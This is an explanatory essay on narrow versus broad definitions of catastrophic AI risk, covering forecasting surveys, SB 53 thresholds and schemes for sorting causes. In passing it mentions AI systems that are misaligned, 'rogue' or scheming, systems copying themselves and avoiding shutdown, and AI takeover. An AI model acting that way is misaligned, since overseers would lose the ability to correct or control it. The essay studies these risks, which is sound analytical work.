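# Narrow and Broad Definitions of Catastrophic AI Risk, and How They Affect Policy Disagreement

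## What a definition of AI catastrophe decides

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause, or help cause, very large-scale harm. People use the phrase for different events: a pandemic that terrorists start with help from a chatbot, a system that its developers can no longer switch off, or a gradual transfer of public decisions to machines that eventually becomes irreversible. They also differ on how bad an event has to be. Some writers mean human extinction, and others mean a disaster about as deadly as a plane crash. Much of the argument over AI policy is between people who define catastrophe differently, often without saying so, and who can therefore disagree about whether the same safeguard is urgent or pointless.

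### Hazard, harm and risk

A harm is damage to people or to things they value, and a hazard is something that could lead to harm. *Name it to tame it*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), defines an "AI incident" as an event in which an AI system leads to actual harm, and an "AI hazard" as one in which the harm is only potential. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) places the hazard earlier in the chain of events, treating a model's capability as the hazard even while nobody misuses it. For example, a model's ability to help build a biological weapon is the hazard, the release of the germ is the event, and mass injury and death are the consequence. The sequence from the source of danger to the harm is called a causal pathway.

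*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment that governments initiated at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, defines risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. A one-in-a-thousand chance of 60,000 deaths and the certainty of 60 deaths have the same expected toll, but few people would plan for them in the same way. Anyone who sets the threshold for "catastrophe" somewhere between 60 and 60,000 deaths has decided that only the first counts as a catastrophic risk.

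Existential risk is the part of catastrophic risk that threatens humanity's long-term potential. A catastrophe need not go that far, and Chin's example is several million deaths or a severe disruption of the world's social and political order. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) defines an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for a desirable future. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes an existential catastrophe as one from which humanity could not recover, and gives extinction and a permanent dystopia as examples. Under both definitions, an existential catastrophe could happen even if everyone survived.

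### Sixty deaths in a week

In a hypothetical case, a criminal seeking a ransom uses an AI system to break into the computers of a group of hospitals. The hospitals close for a week. Ambulances drive further, surgeons postpone operations, and 60 people die who would otherwise have lived. Whether this is an AI catastrophe depends on five choices that anyone defining the term has to make: which kinds of harm count, how much harm is enough, over what period it is measured, which causes count, and how much AI must have contributed.

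The OECD's definition of an AI incident covers injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. The hospital attack qualifies on both health and infrastructure grounds, so it would have been an incident even if every patient had lived. "Incident" is a weaker word than "catastrophe", and the OECD has a separate term, "AI disaster". In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) focus on three harms that the hospital attack does not involve: human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and the permanent loss of people's influence over their future. They argue that a death toll cannot measure these harms. Even a healthy and prosperous population could lose its influence over its future.

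Severity thresholds, the amounts of harm at which an event becomes a catastrophe, range from dozens of people to hundreds of millions. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, sets the threshold at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, according to AGORA's unofficial copy, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). An earlier draft analysed by a California State Assembly committee set it at more than 100. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an outside review of Google DeepMind's argument that one of its systems was acceptably safe. The reviewers found no definition of "severe harm" to check the argument against, so they set their own threshold of more than 100 deaths, thousands of casualties, or more than a billion in economic impact. Sixty deaths would meet SB 53's threshold but not the reviewers', though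 a week without hospitals might meet theirs through casualties or economic impact.

Definitions with higher thresholds exclude the case. OpenAI's safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), sets the threshold for severe harm at thousands of people dead or injured or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The paper's assessors found even this vague because the company didn't tie it to a particular risk or probability. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) calls a risk catastrophic when it affects about a tenth of the world's population, some 800 million people.

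Figures of this kind combine how many people suffer with how badly each one suffers, which Bostrom treats separately. On his scale, death is "crushing", the worst grade, so the hospital attack is as severe for its victims as an extinction would be. But its scope is only local, whereas an existential risk has to affect all or almost all future generations.

Whether a harm counts as catastrophic can depend on its timing, and the probability of catastrophe depends on the period being assessed. SB 53 counts deaths from a single incident, and a week's closure probably is one. If the same criminal spread the 60 deaths over forty smaller attacks in three years, none of the attacks would come near the threshold. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves observes that humanity will eventually die out, if only because the universe will run down, so "extinction" alone is a poor definition of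 existential catastrophe; the extinction has to be premature. Sienicki and Sienicki add that a probability of avoiding extinction means little unless its author states the period it covers.

A definition also decides which causes count. The usual candidates are misuse, in which a person deliberately does harm with an AI system; accident, in which a system or an organisation fails without anyone intending harm; misalignment, in which the AI system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend; and structural risk, which comes from incentives and conditions such as competition between companies. Authors draw the boundaries between these causes differently, especially around accidents. The hospital attack may fit several categories. It looks like misuse, but the criminal wanted money, not deaths, the hospitals may have neglected their backups, and the company behind the AI system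 may have rushed its safety tests because a rival was about to release a product.

The attack passed SB 53's threshold, but according to AGORA's copy of the text, an attack like this one counts only if the model acted with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The 60 deaths therefore fall outside the definition if the criminal directed the break-in step by step, but probably fall inside it if he gave the order to an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks by itself, and left it unsupervised.

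Finally, suppose he could have bought equally good break-in software on an internet forum. This makes no difference under the OECD definition, which requires only that the AI system lead to the harm "directly or indirectly". The Californian test requires that the model "materially contribute" to the harm. Bengio and colleagues use "marginal risk" to mean the danger a model adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. By that measure, the AI system's contribution to the 60 deaths may be close to zero.

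### Narrow in one respect, broad in another

"Narrow" and "broad" can describe any of these choices, so the terms are unclear unless the choice is specified. In the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, whose definitions appear in GovInfo's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, the US Congress defined "existential risk" narrowly by outcome, as human extinction only, but broadly by cause. The threats Congress considered range from asteroids and supervolcanoes to nuclear war and emerging technologies, and the technological threats may be "intentional or accidental". Congress also defined a "catastrophic incident", without a numerical threshold, as a natural or man-made disaster that causes extraordinary casualties or severe disruption to an area. A lawyer could argue that the hospital attack qualifies, and AI's role in it would be irrelevant. SB 53 is nearly the reverse of the existential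 risk definition, with a low threshold for harm and a short list of causes.

A broad definition can also separate catastrophes by cause. Hendrycks and colleagues include many kinds of catastrophe but sort them by source into malicious use, competitive races, organisational failures and "rogue" AI systems that people cannot control, and they suggest different remedies for each.

The term "systemic risks" can refer to a kind of cause or to a size of harm. In their safety report, Bengio and colleagues use it for risks that arise because AI changes how people behave and how organisations and societies work. As they note, the European Union's AI Act uses it mainly to indicate the size of harm, applying it to risks of large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. A European official and a reader of the safety report could disagree about whether an AI-assisted bioweapon is a systemic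 risk simply because they define the term differently.

### What each use requires

How good a definition is depends on its purpose. A forecaster needs one that specifies an outcome and a date, so that people who disagree today can later agree on whether the outcome occurred by then. It doesn't need to specify the causes. Bostrom wrote that estimates of 10–20% for total existential risk this century were fairly typical among people who had examined the matter. Readers will misunderstand that figure unless they know that it includes causes other than AI and outcomes other than extinction.

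A risk modeler needs the steps in between: the AI system's skill at finding software flaws, the break-in, the closure, and the ambulance that arrives too late. A toll of 40 rather than 60 would hardly change the model, but it would determine whether the event meets SB 53's threshold.

Comparing safety measures requires knowing which causes each one addresses. Chin pairs intentional harm with customer identity checks and stronger model security, and unintentional harm with better accountability and the study of past failures. An identity check might have stopped the hospital criminal, but it wouldn't prevent a hospital's own AI software from mixing up two patients' drugs.

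Legislators have the hardest task, because a company must be able to tell in advance whether the law covers it, and a court must be able to tell afterwards whether the company broke it. Neither could do so using a definition like "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential."

### Two claims about separating causes

The argument for estimating each cause of AI catastrophe separately is that a single total hides trade-offs. When a company publishes its model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, anyone can download and run it. Bengio and colleagues credit such open models with significant benefits for research, but warn that nobody can recall them and that their safeguards are easier to remove. Outside researchers might use the weights to find and repair a fault that would have caused a deadly accident, while a terrorist group uses them to plan an attack. The risk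 of accident would then fall and the risk of misuse would rise, but a single total would show only the net change, which may be zero. Two people who agree on the total may still want opposite laws about publishing weights because one mainly fears accidents and the other mainly fears terrorists, and the total would not show this difference. Separate estimates add little, however, if most safeguards lower every kind of risk together.

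The opposing view is that separating risks leaves out harms that combine several causes or build up gradually, and divides people who could act together. If the hospital attack is classified only as "misuse", for example, the commercial race that weakened the AI system's safeguards is left out. Hendrycks and colleagues sort risks into categories, but they also say that severe malicious use could destabilise society and so make the other risks more likely.

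Gradual harm raises a different difficulty. If E is an existential outcome and C a civilisation-scale catastrophe, Sienicki and Sienicki write the total probability as

P(E) = P(E and C) + P(E and not C).

The last term covers, for instance, a slow and permanent loss of human influence with no disaster along the way, and they insist that anyone who leaves the term out must openly assume that it is zero. A list of attacks and accidents omits this kind of loss. But lists can be extended, and Chin has separate entries for gradual and sudden loss of control. Adding entries answers the complaint about slow harms better than the complaint about combined ones, because it doesn't show how the entries affect each other.

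The California legislators who passed SB 53 named "both malicious uses and malfunctions" among their concerns. Members who worried only about hackers could vote for the same reporting duties as members who worried only about runaway systems. If the bill's sponsors had first asked everyone to rank the two dangers, they might have lost votes, even though the duties did not depend on the answer.

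## Choosing the outcome, the threshold and the time span

A forecast of AI catastrophe gives the probability P(x, t) that AI causes harm of at least x before date t. This probability can't rise as x increases or fall as t moves later. Two people whose forecasts differ widely at one threshold and date may nearly agree at another. Harm can be measured on the single scale x only if everyone counts the same thing, such as deaths. If a definition also covers financial loss, suffering or loss of control, someone has to decide how to weigh these harms against each other.

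### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned forecasters

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Specialists and "superforecasters" (generalists with strong records at prediction) estimated the chances of various disasters and tried to persuade each other, mostly without success on AI. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

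*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the institute's next project, an "adversarial collaboration" in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It brought together 22 people in April and May 2023. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, all of whom had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the organisers expected them to put the probability of existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that funded the project, recommended some of them. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

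The useful evidence is how the gap between the groups changed when the same 22 people answered a different question. The size of the gap doesn't show what AI researchers in general think, because the organisers picked the participants because they disagreed.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either human extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse". A collapse counted as unrecoverable if, starting before 2100 and lasting at least a million years, the world's yearly output stayed below $1 trillion (in 2022 dollars) or its population stayed below one million. The median probability fell from 25% at the start to 20% at the end among concerned participants, and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among sceptics.

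The organisers also asked for the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. Then, at a participant's suggestion, they ran a survey on a broad set of bad outcomes caused by AI: extinction by any route, a halving of the population, or average human well-being falling below 4 on a 10-point scale. The table shows the median answers and the gap between them, both as a ratio and in percentage points.

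| Outcome | Period | Concerned | Sceptics | Ratio | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe | by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 167 | 19.9 |
| More than 60% of humanity dead within five years | by 2100 | 32% | 1% | 32 | 31 |
| Any of the broad set of bad outcomes | by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 4.6 | 27.4 |
| Any of the broad set of bad outcomes | next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 1.3 | 10 |

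Between the first row and the second, the ratio falls to about a fifth of its value, while the gap in points grows by more than half. The sceptics' forecast rises eightfold and the concerned group's only 1.6-fold, but the sceptics start from such a low figure that their forecast rises by less than one point, compared with twelve for the concerned group. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest several reasons why sceptics find mass death more likely than extinction, including the difficulty of killing people in remote places and the chance that society would respond once a disaster was under way. They also conclude that the two groups disagree about more than whether a handful of people would survive.

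Whether the two groups moved closer on the second question depends on what the estimates are used for. Suppose a safeguard halves the risk, whatever the risk is. On the first question, that is a reduction of 10 percentage points for the concerned forecaster and 0.06 for the sceptic. On the second, it is 16 points and half a point, so they disagree more about the safeguard's value. Odds are more useful for working out how much evidence it would take to change the sceptic's mind. By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing some evidence are the odds before it, multiplied by how much likelier that evidence is if the catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. The groups are closer on this measure, because the sceptic would need evidence about 208 times likelier if the catastrophe is coming to go from 0.12% to 20% on the first question, but only about 47 times likelier to go from 1% to 32% on the second.

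Neither measure is very reliable with only 11 people in each group. The ratio of 167 compares medians, and it drops to about 52 if the groups' means (23.8% and 0.46%) are used instead. Among the sceptics alone, the final forecasts ranged from 0.0001% to 2%, a factor of 20,000, yet the people who gave the lowest and highest forecasts probably wouldn't have disagreed about much in practice.

The 2022 tournament shows the same pattern in a larger group. Its organisers also asked about a "catastrophe" on the scale of 800 million deaths, to which the median AI expert gave a 12% probability and the median superforecaster 2.13%. The ratio between the two medians is 5.6, compared with 7.9 for extinction, while the gap is 9.9 percentage points, compared with 2.6. These figures are also imprecise. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) gives the tournament's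 95% intervals for extinction from AI as 0.49% to 10% for the AI experts and 0.10% to 0.75% for the superforecasters, which overlap.

The 2023 groups do not seem to have been talking past each other, since they used the same written definition and each could summarise the other's arguments well. Of the forecasting questions they devised that would have an answer by 2030, one of the most promising was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find systems able to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would be expected to shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 points to about 21.5. Replacing one outcome with another changed the measured gap far more.

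### Separating breadth from time

People tend to quote the last row of the table because 40% and 30% look like near agreement. That row differs from the first in both the range of outcomes and the period, so it would be a mistake to attribute the apparent agreement to the broad definition alone.

In the survey, with the date held at 2100, moving from existential catastrophe to the broad set cuts the ratio between the groups from 167 to 4.6, which is most of the fall, but widens the gap from 19.9 points to 27.4. Extending the period to a thousand years then cuts the ratio to 1.3 and the gap to 10 points, so only the longer period narrows the gap in points.

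The longer period has this effect because the groups expect the danger in different centuries. For 2100 to 2200, the concerned group's median forecast was 3% and the sceptics' was 12%. For 2200 to 3023, the medians were 1% and 20%. The concerned forecasters think that if things go badly, they will probably do so this century, whereas the sceptics think the danger will take much longer to arrive. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant thinking tasks by 2100 (88% for the concerned, 90% for the sceptics). One sceptic said his view of the risk would be substantially different if the question were about the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century.

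This calculation has limits. Medians can't simply be added together. The sceptics' medians for the three periods sum to 39.6%, but their median for the whole thousand years was 30%. The results also include no thousand-year forecast for existential catastrophe alone, so we can't lengthen the period before broadening the outcome to see whether the longer period alone would have closed the gap. Rosenberg and colleagues also warn that most evidence on the accuracy of such judgements covers periods of two years or less. Two people who know nothing about the year 2800 may both give middling answers, and their agreement would then reflect a shared lack of information.

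Even if the agreement is real, the two groups may still disagree about policy. The concerned group places most of its 40% before 2100, while the sceptics place only about a quarter of their 30% there. A sceptic could accept a 30% chance of disaster over the millennium and still want to spend the next twenty years gathering evidence before restricting anything. A concerned forecaster would see those twenty years as a large part of the time available.

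The survey also broke down the risk of extinction by 2100 into three causes. The concerned group's median was 12% for an AI causing extinction intentionally, 3% for an AI causing it unintentionally, and 0.5% for people misusing AI to cause it. The sceptics' medians were 0.02%, 0.01% and 0.03%, so the groups differ by factors of 600, 300 and about 17. Misuse is the least likely of the three causes for the concerned group and the most likely for the sceptics. For a severe fall in well-being caused by misuse, the sceptics gave the higher estimate, at 4% compared with 2% for the concerned group. A survey that asked only about extinction caused intentionally by AI would therefore show a very large disagreement, while one that asked only about a fall in well-being caused by misuse would show the sceptics as the more worried group.

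### A catastrophe with survivors

The 2023 study's definition leaves out the case that worried Sienicki and Sienicki, in which humanity prospers but permanently loses its influence over the future. If AI systems governed eight billion comfortable people who could never regain control, output and population would stay far above the study's limits, so the outcome would not count as a catastrophe.

The choice of outcome affected at least one forecast. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts during the project, and one of them did so by moving some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI "takeover", which need not kill everyone. Someone who saw only the totals would think that person had become less worried.

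A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary of the study objected on these grounds, calling the focus on extinction "confusing and possibly misleading". The reader thought extinction perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes from AI in general, but otherwise roughly shared the concerned group's probabilities. At that ratio, someone who gives extremely bad outcomes a 30% chance would give extinction 6%. That is near the bottom of the concerned group's final answers, which ranged from 2.4% to 55%, even though this person would be about as alarmed as the rest of the group. We can't tell from the study how common this view is. The concerned group's median for the broad set of outcomes by 2100 was only 1.75 times its median for existential catastrophe, but the broad set also leaves out futures in which people live comfortably after losing control.

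Still, headcount and output are good measures for defining the outcome because strangers can agree on how to count them. Influence is much harder to define. The organisers asked when AI would displace people as the main influence on the course of events. The median answer was 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among the sceptics, three of whom answered "never". The same reader pointed out that many different futures might qualify. People might defer to AI advisers who faithfully represent their interests, gradually enhance themselves until they were a kind of AI, or carefully choose AI successors who shared their aims. Some participants said they would not necessarily regard displacement as bad. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged that its definition of "AI takeover" might not match people's intuitions about which futures are good, and listed better definitions as a topic for later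 research.

However, the main question's precision doesn't make its forecasts fully checkable. Nobody can wait a million years to see whether a collapse was unrecoverable, and nobody would be left after an extinction to score the forecasts. The exact figures do ensure that both groups picture the same event while they argue. The question about 60% of humanity dying within five years also has this advantage, and survivors could check the answer.

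### Fifty deaths or a tenth of humanity

A much lower threshold changes which groups look optimistic. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey conducted from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The institute asked AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public how likely it was that, before the end of 2050, an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median expert answered 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%.

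Superforecasters made up most of the sceptics in 2023, and here they are slightly more pessimistic than the experts. The panels were different and three years apart, and AI changed a good deal in between, so the choice of threshold may not have caused the reversal. Still, one would expect this result from people who doubted that AI would end humanity but always accepted that it could do serious harm.

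The hospital attack, with its 60 deaths, would easily meet this threshold. Both experts and superforecasters estimated that if such an event happens at all, there is a 50% chance it happens by 2035 and a 25% chance it happens by 2031. Multiplying these by the experts' 62% gives roughly a 31% chance by 2035 and 15% by 2031.

The institute then asked about a far larger AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The forecasters gave answers for two scenarios of AI progress, a slow one in which AI is no more than a capable assistant, and a rapid one in which by 2030 it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median expert's answers were as follows.

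| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

So for the same year, 2050, the median expert gives 62% for one threshold and between 1% and 5% for the other. A senator who wants to regulate AI and one who doesn't could both accurately quote the survey's chance of an "AI catastrophe" and give figures that differ by a factor of more than ten.

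The choice of date matters about as much. Compared with slow progress, rapid progress makes the catastrophe about twelve times likelier by 2030 and five times likelier by 2050 or 2100. Moving the deadline from 2030 to 2100 makes it 25 times likelier in the slow world and ten times likelier in the rapid one. Two forecasters with opposite views on how quickly AI is improving can therefore give the same number by using different dates. In the table, 1% is both the risk by 2030 in the rapid world and the risk by 2050 in the slow one.

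The choice of threshold also affects which causes a definition covers, even unintentionally. For the smaller event, forecasters most often had in mind errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and cyberattacks. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and deliberate weaponisation. A fleet of faulty driverless buses could kill 50 people but not 800 million, so raising the threshold from the first figure to the second removes transport accidents from the definition. The forecasters' main disagreement about the larger event was whether a disaster would get that far, since some expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into acting first. On that view, the smaller event makes the larger one less likely, and combining the two under one heading would hide that connection.

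The share of the risk that experts attributed to AI also varied. In the rapid world, the median expert gave a 10% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 and a 15% chance of one from any cause. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated the ratio of the two for each expert and found a median of about two-thirds, compared with roughly 30% in the slow world. Experts who attributed a high share to AI argued that it was becoming so entangled with every route to catastrophe that they could hardly imagine one without it. Others thought the main dangers that don't involve AI were substantial enough on their own. The experts may disagree partly about the future and partly about how much AI must contribute before a catastrophe counts as AI-related.

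### What "or" does

Many thresholds can be met by either deaths or financial loss. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used one in a survey of 272 specialists in AI risk. It was a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, see one another's answers and reasons, and may revise their own. Between September and November 2025, each expert rated the risks they knew about, out of 24 kinds. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how severe they expected the harm to be over the next five years. The catastrophic level meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or civilisation-scale damage to things such as democracy or privacy.

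If governments and companies carried on as they were, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching that level. The five risks with the highest average severity were dangerous AI capabilities (21.5% chance of catastrophe), weapons and cyberattacks (21%), the concentration of power (18%), competition between developers (16.6%), and false information (12.8%). Misaligned AI was not among those five, but the experts gave it a higher chance of catastrophe than false information, at about 17%. Even if everyone took practical and cost-effective precautions, they gave all 24 risks a more than 5% chance of catastrophe.

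By contrast, the median expert on the 2026 panel gave at most a 1% chance that a tenth of humanity would die through AI by 2030. Some of the difference probably comes from who was surveyed. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried. But the definitions differ so much that the two results hardly conflict. A million deaths is about an eight-hundredth of the toll the panel considered, and the Delphi definition did not require any deaths.

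If D is the event that the deaths exceed their limit and M the event that the money does, then

P(D or M) = P(D) + P(M) − P(D and M).

Suppose that for some risk the chance of a million deaths is 1%, the chance of losing $100 billion is 15%, and anything that killed a million people would also cost at least $100 billion. The chance of both is then 1%, so the chance of at least one is 1 + 15 − 1, or 15%. Raising the death threshold from a million to 800 million would not change that figure. The condition that is easier to meet determines the forecast, but a reader who sees "more than a million deaths or..." is likely to remember the deaths.

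Whether the death condition or the dollar condition is easier to meet depends on the ratio between them. The Delphi study puts a million deaths at the same level as $100 billion, which works out at $100,000 per death. The panel's threshold is 50 deaths or $100 billion, which works out at $2 billion per death. Presumably neither team meant to put a price on a life, but as a result the $100 billion condition is probably the easier one to meet in the Delphi study and the harder one in the panel.

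Setting a financial limit also raises the question of whether to add up small harms. Saeri and colleagues first set the limit at $10 billion, then raised it after a pilot test because some risks were already causing more damage than that every year. They acknowledge that the new limit leaves a gap in the scale: a loss of $50 billion falls between "severe", which stops at $10 billion, and "catastrophic". Existing losses may still reach the new limit if they are added up over several years. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025. Five years at that rate comes to more than $100 billion, although this figure doesn't separate out the share caused by AI. An expert who added up five years of fraud could therefore reach the catastrophic level on present trends, while an expert who was thinking of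 a single enormous theft would not.

The third condition, on intangible harm, makes comparison harder still. Saeri and colleagues concede that a permanent authoritarian regime might be comparable to 100 million deaths rather than one million. They also say that experts may have concentrated on whichever of the ten areas of harm was easiest to picture. Those who gave false information a 12.8% chance of catastrophe were probably not thinking mostly of a million deaths. They may have had ruined elections or financial losses in mind, but we can't tell which from a single figure. Yet without the third condition, the definition would count only deaths and dollars, and would largely miss the danger of concentrated power. It would be better to keep all three conditions and ask for a separate probability for each.

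Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the 18 risks into a single probability. If each had a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be about 85%, but the researchers did not ask for a joint probability and the risks are probably correlated. Some also overlap: an AI system that helps somebody make a bioweapon could belong under both weapons and dangerous capabilities.

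### The same outcome in other words

The wording of the question affects the answer even when the outcome is roughly the same. In October 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. They asked all respondents to suppose that machines could one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity. The median probability given to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5%, and 38% of respondents gave it at least 10%.

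Each respondent to a further set of questions received one of three versions at random. The first was about the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species, and 47% of those who received it answered 10% or more. The second specified human inability to control advanced AI as the cause, and 51% answered 10% or more. The third began with the same words as the first, and 41% answered 10% or more.

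These results are hard to reconcile logically. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI advances could lead to extinction, so the second version describes a narrower event than the first and can't be more probable. "Extremely bad" outcomes ought to include extinction and anything comparable to it, and the general question even asked people to assume that very powerful machines would exist, yet it drew fewer answers of 10% or more than any of the other three. A possible explanation is that naming a specific danger brings it to mind, while asking people to divide 100% among five outcomes reminds them of the other four. The difference between 47% and 51% could easily be chance, since 1,321 people answered one version and 661 the other. The drop to 38% is harder to attribute to chance, but the format of the question changed along with its wording.

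A ten-point difference between surveys in the share of "worried" researchers may come from the questionnaire. This effect is small compared with the effects of threshold and date. The medians in all four cases were 5% or 10%, whereas changing the threshold lowered the 2026 panel's figure from 62% to single digits.

The wording of a question about dates can also change the answer. Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents for the probability that machines would outperform people at every task within a given number of years, and asked the other half how many years it would take for that probability to reach a given level. Consistent answers to the two questions would give the same curve, but the first group reached an even chance after 34 years and the second after 17. If people treat catastrophes as they treat milestones, asking "how likely is a catastrophe by 2050?" should produce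 answers that imply a lower risk than asking "by when is a catastrophe as likely as not?"

Estimates of very small probabilities are the most sensitive to how the question is asked. According to Grace and colleagues, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI in the 2022 tournament differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the organisers asked. The estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of some other rare events. Specialists may be less suggestible, but this is a reason for caution about the sceptics' estimates of hundredths of a per cent, and about any ratio that divides by one of them.

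### Choosing a threshold

A threshold is most useful at a point where the right response changes. After the hospital attack, courts could award compensation and the hospitals could reopen. If a million people died in one country, its government would need help from others. After an extinction, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation. Someone designing an insurance scheme therefore needs a threshold at the level of the hospital attack, while someone deciding whether to permit an experiment that can't be undone needs one at extinction.

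When a forecast has to serve several purposes, asking the same people about several thresholds is better than looking for a compromise between them. They might give the chance of at least 50 deaths, at least a million deaths, the death of at least a tenth of humanity, and extinction, each by 2030, 2050 and 2100. This produces twelve numbers instead of one, but the organisers can check them for consistency, because the probabilities must never rise as the harm gets larger or fall as the date gets later. A forecaster whose answers break this rule has misread something, and the organisers can follow up. Asking about several dates would also have settled a question the 2023 study left open, whether a longer period brings the two groups together on extinction as well.

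Question writers should ask separately about deaths, financial losses and loss of control. If a law or headline needs a single figure, they can join the three with "or", provided they also publish the separate figures. Each question also needs a deadline for the forecast and a period within which the harm must occur. Requiring the deaths to occur within five years keeps ordinary mortality from being mistaken for a catastrophe, but it would also exclude a decline that killed 60% of humanity over fifty years. Question writers should say whether they intend that exclusion, and whether many small losses count as one large one.

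There are several signs of a bad choice. If an ordinary recent year meets the threshold, it is too low for the word "catastrophe". If nearly every forecaster answers below 0.1%, the survey is probably measuring how people handle tiny numbers more than what they believe about AI. If someone's answer changes but their level of worry doesn't, as with the participant who moved probability to a takeover, the definition has left out part of what that person fears. If changing the financial threshold reorders the list of risks, the list mostly ranks them by financial loss.

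Researchers should also ask, before measuring a disagreement, how large it would have to be to matter. One of the sceptics in the 2023 study thought that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying warranted the same policy response as a 25% chance, because both were far too high. If the concerned group agrees, the 31-point gap between the two groups on that question need not lead them to disagree about any law.

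## Sorting catastrophes by cause

Two forecasters who agree on an outcome, a threshold and a date can still disagree about how the catastrophe would happen, and therefore about how to prevent it. Researchers have proposed several schemes for sorting AI catastrophes by cause. The schemes look alike, partly because each has a category for people who do harm on purpose, but one sorts disasters by whose change of behaviour would have prevented them, and another by who, if anyone, meant harm. Two people using different schemes can therefore agree on every fact about a disaster and still put it in different categories.

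### Four schemes

When Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) wrote *Thinking About Risks From AI*, most analysts divided AI risks into misuse and accidents. Those worried about misuse wanted to restrict bad actors' access to the technology or punish them, while those worried about accidents wanted engineers to make systems more robust and easier to understand. Both groups concentrated on the last step before the harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed a structural perspective, in which analysts look further back, at the incentives and surroundings that lead people to take risks.

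"Thinking About Risks From AI: Accidents, Misuse and Structure" calls the important cause of a harm structural if changing one person's or one system's behaviour would not have made the harm much less likely. After an avalanche, for example, it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set the snow moving. The article's historical example is the First World War. On one prominent account, Europe's railway timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which made the war more likely and larger, although nobody misused the railways and the trains ran as intended. (Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered.) Its main AI example is nuclear deterrence. A state that fears losing its missiles and submarines to a surprise attack has a reason to strike early. If AI made those weapons easier to find, war would become more likely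 even if no AI system took part in the fighting.

Hendrycks and colleagues sort catastrophes by four kinds of cause: malicious use is intentional, the AI race is environmental or structural, organisational failure is accidental and rogue AI is internal. Historical disasters support separating organisational failure from the race. The space race had largely died down when the Challenger shuttle exploded in 1986, and the Chernobyl reactor belonged to a state project with no international competitor to beat. In 1979, poor maintenance and a procedural failure at a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk released anthrax that killed at least 66 people, more than SB 53's threshold requires. If organisations fail like this without competition, ending the AI race wouldn't prevent such failures.

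*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, groups together dangers that call for similar precautions. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means a system at least as good as the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks.) The four groups differ mainly in which actor, if any, has bad intent. In misuse, the user tells the system to do harm against the developer's wishes. In misalignment, the AI system knowingly does harm that the developer didn't intend. In a mistake, the system causes harm without knowing it. The paper's example is an AI agent that overloads a power line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. Structural risks come from many people, organisations or systems acting together, with no single one at fault.

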